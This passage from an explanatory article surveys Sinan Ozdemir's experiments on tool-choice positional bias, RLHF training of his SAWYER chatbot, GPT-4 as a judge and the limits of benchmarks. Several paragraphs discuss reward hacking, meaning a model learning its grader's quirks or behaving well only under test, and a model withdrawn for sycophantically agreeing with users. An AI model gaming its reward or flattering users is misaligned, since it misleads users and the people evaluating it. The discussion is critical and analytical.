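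The gap is to be expected from the two designs. Ozdemir's tasks had a right answer, which the models usually found, whereas all five services in *BiasBusters* were right, so the models had little besides position to choose by. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that position mattered more in groups where no service was a clear favourite. Ozdemir's result is therefore the better guide for developers whose tools do different jobs, and *BiasBusters* is the better guide for those whose agents choose among competing suppliers.

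The position a model favours can change. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two models chose the first of two identical listings 72 percentage points more often than the second. But one of them strongly favoured the second position when the listing with sales praise belonged to a tool that couldn't handle the request. Wording could also outweigh order. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models picked the tool with the most sales talk in every trial, wherever it was listed.

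Shuffling the list for each request is an easy way to stop any one tool from benefiting every time, but the model may still pick a wrong tool because it came first. For interchangeable services, Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having the model narrow the list to the tools that can do the job, then having a program pick one of them at random. Ozdemir's five tools were not interchangeable, so a developer in his position still has to measure how often the model picks the right one.

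## Published views on alignment, bias and benchmarks

Ozdemir published several experiments in AI Office Hours, the newsletter he started in June 2023. They cover how agents choose tools, alignment, the use of LLMs to grade other LLMs' answers, and the limits of benchmarks. As of mid-2026, the latest issue was from April 2025, so all the models he tested there are now old.

### What he means by alignment

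In October 2023 Ozdemir defined alignment broadly, as making an AI system behave the way a human wants. By March 2024 he was using the word more narrowly, for fine-tuning a model to follow "a certain set of standards and styles". In SuperDataScience's *Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), he called the concept "a bit nebulous" and separated two ideas that people often confuse. The first is alignment to instructions, which means training a model to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. The second is guardrails, which keep the model helpful and away from harmful subjects.

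AI safety researchers often use "alignment" for a harder problem than Ozdemir does, which is whether a very capable system will pursue the goals its developers intended, even in situations they never tested. Ozdemir says testing a model is the way to find out whether it is aligned. That works for his definition, but it can't settle the harder problem, because a model can behave well in tests for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. For example, a model that has learned to please its grader will look aligned as long as the grader and the user want the same thing.

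The narrow definition is useful to someone building a product because it forces them to decide what to measure. This is easier for facts than for style. Ozdemir's example of style is the "fun mode" of the chatbot Grok, where somebody has to decide what counts as fun.

Ozdemir tried to measure style himself when he trained FLAN-T5, a Google model, to write more neutral news summaries. He rewarded it with scores from two existing classifiers, one for grammar and one for neutral tone. The tone classifier scored "hello" at 0.85, "I love you!" at −0.75 and "I hate you" at −0.57. After training, both scores rose slightly, and the model tended to use words like "announced" rather than words like "scrapped".

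If a government really did scrap a plan, "announced" is calmer than "scrapped" but less informative. The classifier detects emotional tone, so Ozdemir's improvement was in tone, which is not quite the same as neutrality. A summary can be flat in tone and still leave out one side of a dispute.

### SAWYER

Ozdemir's larger alignment project was a chatbot called SAWYER, short for "Sinan's Attempt at Wise Yet Engaging Responses". He described one version in March 2024, in *LLMs Aligned! But to what end?* He began with Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and used the version without chat training. That version may respond to a question by continuing the text instead of answering it.

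He trained it in three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Ozdemir trained Llama on example conversations so that it learned to reply. In a similar exercise a few months earlier, he had counted only the errors in the model's replies, so that it didn't also learn to write the user's questions.
2. **Reward training.** He took a set of replies that people had scored and trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to tell the preferred replies from the others. The result was a reward model, which gives a positive number to a reply people would probably like and a negative number to one they wouldn't.
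3. **Reinforcement learning.** He gave SAWYER new prompts with no replies attached. SAWYER wrote the replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted SAWYER's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The last step needs a restraint, because a model that chases reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ozdemir therefore also took account of how far SAWYER had moved from the model it started as. He explains this in words. In the usual formula for the method, training maximises the average of

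*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × ln( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply and *r* is the reward model's score. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the current model writes that reply, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets how much drift costs. Averaged over many replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

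In a hypothetical example, a reply scores 2.0 and β is 0.1. If the current model is 20 times as likely to write the reply as the starting model was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or about 0.3, which leaves a reward of about 1.7. If it is 20,000 times as likely, the penalty is about 1.0, which leaves about half the reward.

Ozdemir asked the model the same question at each stage of training. The original Llama seemed to be writing a multiple-choice test. The fine-tuned version answered the question, and the version with reinforcement learning gave the chattiest answer. He admits he more or less cherry-picked this example, so he also ran a test set of conversations. After reinforcement learning, the average reward was higher and the scores varied much less.

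He then tried two benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, from which he used the part on world religions. The scores barely changed, and he concluded that this kind of training can make a model more pleasant to talk to without making it smarter.

That is a fair reading for SAWYER, whose reward model had learned what people prefer and had no separate way to check facts. It would be too strong for reinforcement learning in general, since a developer can also reward correct answers. Ozdemir described such training in SuperDataScience's *LLM Benchmarks Are Lying to You (And What to Do Instead)* (2025). An LLM attempts a task, a program lowers its score if, for example, the output is in the wrong format, and the LLM tries again.

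The rise in reward shows that the training worked as an optimisation, but not that people would like the replies more. The test conversations were new, but the grader was the same reward model that SAWYER had been trained to score well on. That model only approximates people's taste, and SAWYER may have learned its quirks. If RoBERTa happened to overrate chatty replies, for instance, a chattier SAWYER would score higher whether or not people liked its replies. The narrower spread of scores has the same problem. People comparing the two versions' replies without knowing which was which would have given much better evidence.

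Ozdemir knew about the risk, since he listed "Why higher rewards isn't always a good thing" among the topics of the workshop he was advertising. In the 2025 interview he gave a much bigger example, a model that OpenAI withdrew within a week of its release that spring because it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI later said it had changed the reward.

### GPT-4 as a judge

People are slow and expensive graders, so developers often use one LLM to judge another's answers. In December 2023 Ozdemir tested how closely GPT-4's judgements matched people's. He used pairs of answers to the same question, where people had already scored each answer, and stopped at 4,877 pairs, about 3% of the data, because his bill was nearing $200.

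For each pair, GPT-4 had to give a reason and then a number from 1 to 9. A 1 meant a strong preference for the first answer, a 9 meant a strong preference for the second, and a 5 meant they were equally good.

The people hadn't used that scale, so Ozdemir converted their scores. He subtracted the first answer's score from the second's and mapped the difference *d*, which could be anywhere from −10 to 10, onto a range of 1 to 9. A straight-line conversion, for example, would be 5 + 0.4*d*. GPT-4 matched the converted score exactly in 6% of cases and came within one point in 25%.

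Those figures are so low that they reflect the conversion more than GPT-4's performance. A judge that picked whole numbers at random would match a whole-number score about 11% of the time and come within one point of most scores a third of the time. GPT-4 did worse on both measures, which ordinary mistakes wouldn't explain. It's more likely that the two scales don't match. The converted scores peaked at 5, while GPT-4 tended to favor one side over the other.

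The conversion makes such a mismatch likely. Suppose people gave one answer a 9 and the other a 6. The straight-line conversion gives the pair a 3.8, a mild preference for the first answer, but a judge who saw the answers side by side could reasonably call the preference strong and give it a 2. The people also scored each answer separately instead of comparing the two, and somebody who gives both answers an 8 may still like one better. Ozdemir doesn't report how often GPT-4 and the people preferred the same answer, which would have been a more useful figure.

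His other result is less affected by these problems. He looked only at pairs where both answers had received the same human score. Any sensible conversion should give these pairs a 5, but GPT-4 seldom did. Its most common score was 2, nearly twice as common as the next, 7, so it tended to favour whichever answer came first.

This looks like positional bias, but Ozdemir doesn't report running the pairs again with the answers swapped, so the first answers in his data may really have been a little better. A swap would have settled it, since an unbiased judge that gave a pair a 2 the first time should then give it an 8. He did shuffle the options a year later, when he tested how agents choose tools.

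Ozdemir still supported using LLMs as judges, but he recommended showing the judge varied examples, spelling out what makes an answer better, and having a person check at least a few of the results. In 2025 he told SuperDataScience that if ten LLMs give ten different scores, the right judge is the one whose scores match people's, so somebody has to collect human judgements first.

### Thin bodies from an image generator

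In January 2024 Ozdemir wrote about asking GPT-4 to design him an outfit for a wedding with the theme "casual beach formal". He asked to see it on a mannequin with brown hair, and got a slim, handsome figure that didn't look like him. He then asked for one several trouser sizes larger and four to six inches shorter, but the next image was strikingly similar. The figure stayed thin even when he specifically asked for love handles.

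Bored, he asked for a third arm growing out of the head. GPT-4 gave the figure robot arms instead. The third arm appeared only after his next request, for someone stouter and shorter. He also asked for the original outfit on an Indian friend and got almost the same man with slightly different skin.

Ozdemir says this was "not a research study" and that he didn't do much repeated testing. The results could reflect either a bias towards thin bodies, perhaps from the training images, or a system that was bad at changing an image on request. GPT-4 also got the arm wrong at first, which supports the second explanation. To distinguish between these explanations, he could have asked for heavy and thin figures equally often in fresh conversations and compared how often he got what he asked for. He concluded only that companies should advertise their products' known limitations along with their abilities.

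### The case against relying on benchmarks

In April 2025 Ozdemir set out three objections to the way people use benchmarks. He objects to treating a score as the final judgment on a model, but he doesn't want to abolish benchmarks. He told SuperDataScience that without them people could only compare private tests.

Ozdemir's first complaint about benchmarks is that companies treat the scores as targets. AI companies want to top the rankings, so they work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure, and a higher score becomes less informative about everything else. He quotes Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which applies equally to SAWYER's rewards.

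Companies can also choose how to present the numbers. Ozdemir points to the small print in their comparison tables, where "five-shot" means the model was given five worked examples before each question. A buyer who asks the same question without examples may get a worse result. In January 2026 he added on SuperDataScience that companies leave out many benchmarks, including some where their preferred settings don't help.

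He also warns that a score can go out of date without any announcement. His example is GPT-4, which fell from 84% to 51% on a mathematics test between March and June 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports those figures, but only for one narrow task, deciding whether a number is prime. Half of the numbers were prime, so 51% is about what random guessing would score. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, from about 50% to 76%. Chen and his co-authors partly attribute GPT-4's fall to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to.

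Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that the researchers had found a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers and reported a far steeper fall. When Narayanan and Kapoor also tested other numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", neither of which takes any skill at recognising primes. Ozdemir later said he was excited to read their book, *AI Snake Oil*.

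The 84% that Ozdemir cites comes from the revised, balanced test. Always answering "prime" would score only 50% on that test, so the March model had some skill under those conditions. The example therefore supports his point that an update can change results without warning, but not his further claim that the benchmark scores OpenAI published in March were inaccurate, because those scores didn't include this test.

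His second complaint is that test questions leak into training data. Developers usually look for leaks by searching for shared phrases or similar meanings, and a reworded question can get past both checks. Ozdemir cites an experiment by Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who trained Llama 2 on reworded MMLU questions. He says the model would have beaten GPT-4, but the researchers describe the result as "on par with GPT-4".

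He takes some comfort from this because he thinks companies that were cheating would have higher scores. But that only rules out cheating on a large scale, since a weak model trained on a few leaked questions would still score below the leaders, and buyers would still overrate it. He argues more convincingly that outsiders can't check whether companies cheat. When people accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4's scores in 2025, the company denied it, and since Meta doesn't publish its training data, Ozdemir said the public could only take its word.

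Krohn suggested keeping the answers secret. Ozdemir asked who would be in charge of them, and Krohn proposed a university, which could also do the marking. People would still have to trust the university, but trusting one independent marker is easier than trusting every company that enters a model. They also discussed Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Ozdemir likes the blind voting, but he pointed out that it measures preference rather than knowledge, which was also the problem with OpenAI's over-agreeable model.

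Ozdemir's third complaint is that high scores overstate a model's general ability. Many benchmarks that companies report cover mathematics and coding, and scores on these are weak evidence of how well a model writes marketing copy or sorts customer-support messages. Multiple-choice tests are also prone to positional bias, so he suggests asking each question ten times with the options in a different order and checking whether the model gives the same answer. His main recommendation is still that a company choosing a model build its own test set.

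### Looking inside a model

In April 2024 Ozdemir used a technique called probing to find out what models know. He fed them the names of notable dead people, copied out the numbers that each model computed internally, and used linear regression to predict each person's year of birth from those numbers. The experiment bears on the debate over whether LLMs merely memorise statistics or also form some organised picture of the world.

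For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the predicted birth years were typically off by about 80 years and accounted for just over half of the variation in actual birth years. When he tried to predict random numbers the same way, the method failed, as it should have.

The random numbers show that the method doesn't find patterns in noise, but not that Llama had stored information about the individual people, because a name alone can hint at a date. Anyone can guess that a Roman-sounding name belongs to an earlier century than "Albert Einstein" without having heard of the person. Running the probe on invented names in the style of each period would have helped separate information about the people from clues in their names. Ozdemir says that none of the models was a good predictor, and he treats the probe as a rough comparison of how much information each one stores.

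### General intelligence, regulation and risk

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Ozdemir makes fun of its name because it also includes questions about the video games League of Legends and StarCraft. He wrote in April 2025 that he would never pass it himself and would be extremely impressed when an AI did, stressing the "when". But he also wrote that even a score of 100% would not by itself convince him that an AI had reached general intelligence.

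He would first want to know whether the AI could look things up during the exam and whether its makers had trained it on similar questions. He is less interested in whether a model has memorised a fact than in whether it can notice that it doesn't know something, find the missing pieces and put them together. The exam score depends only on the final answer, so it can't distinguish this ability from memorisation.

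Ozdemir also gives the opposing view, that nobody should expect such an exam to help a business choose software, because its purpose is to signal that AI is approaching or passing human intelligence. A very high score would be strong evidence of expert knowledge across many subjects, provided the questions hadn't leaked. But the exam's creators don't claim much more than that. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, they wrote that high accuracy would not alone suggest artificial general intelligence, which is almost exactly Ozdemir's position.

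Ozdemir doesn't discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risk in the newsletter or in his 2024 and 2025 interviews on alignment and benchmarks. Krohn, not Ozdemir, wrote the remark in the foreword to Ozdemir's *Building Agentic AI* that AI will probably neither save humanity nor doom it.
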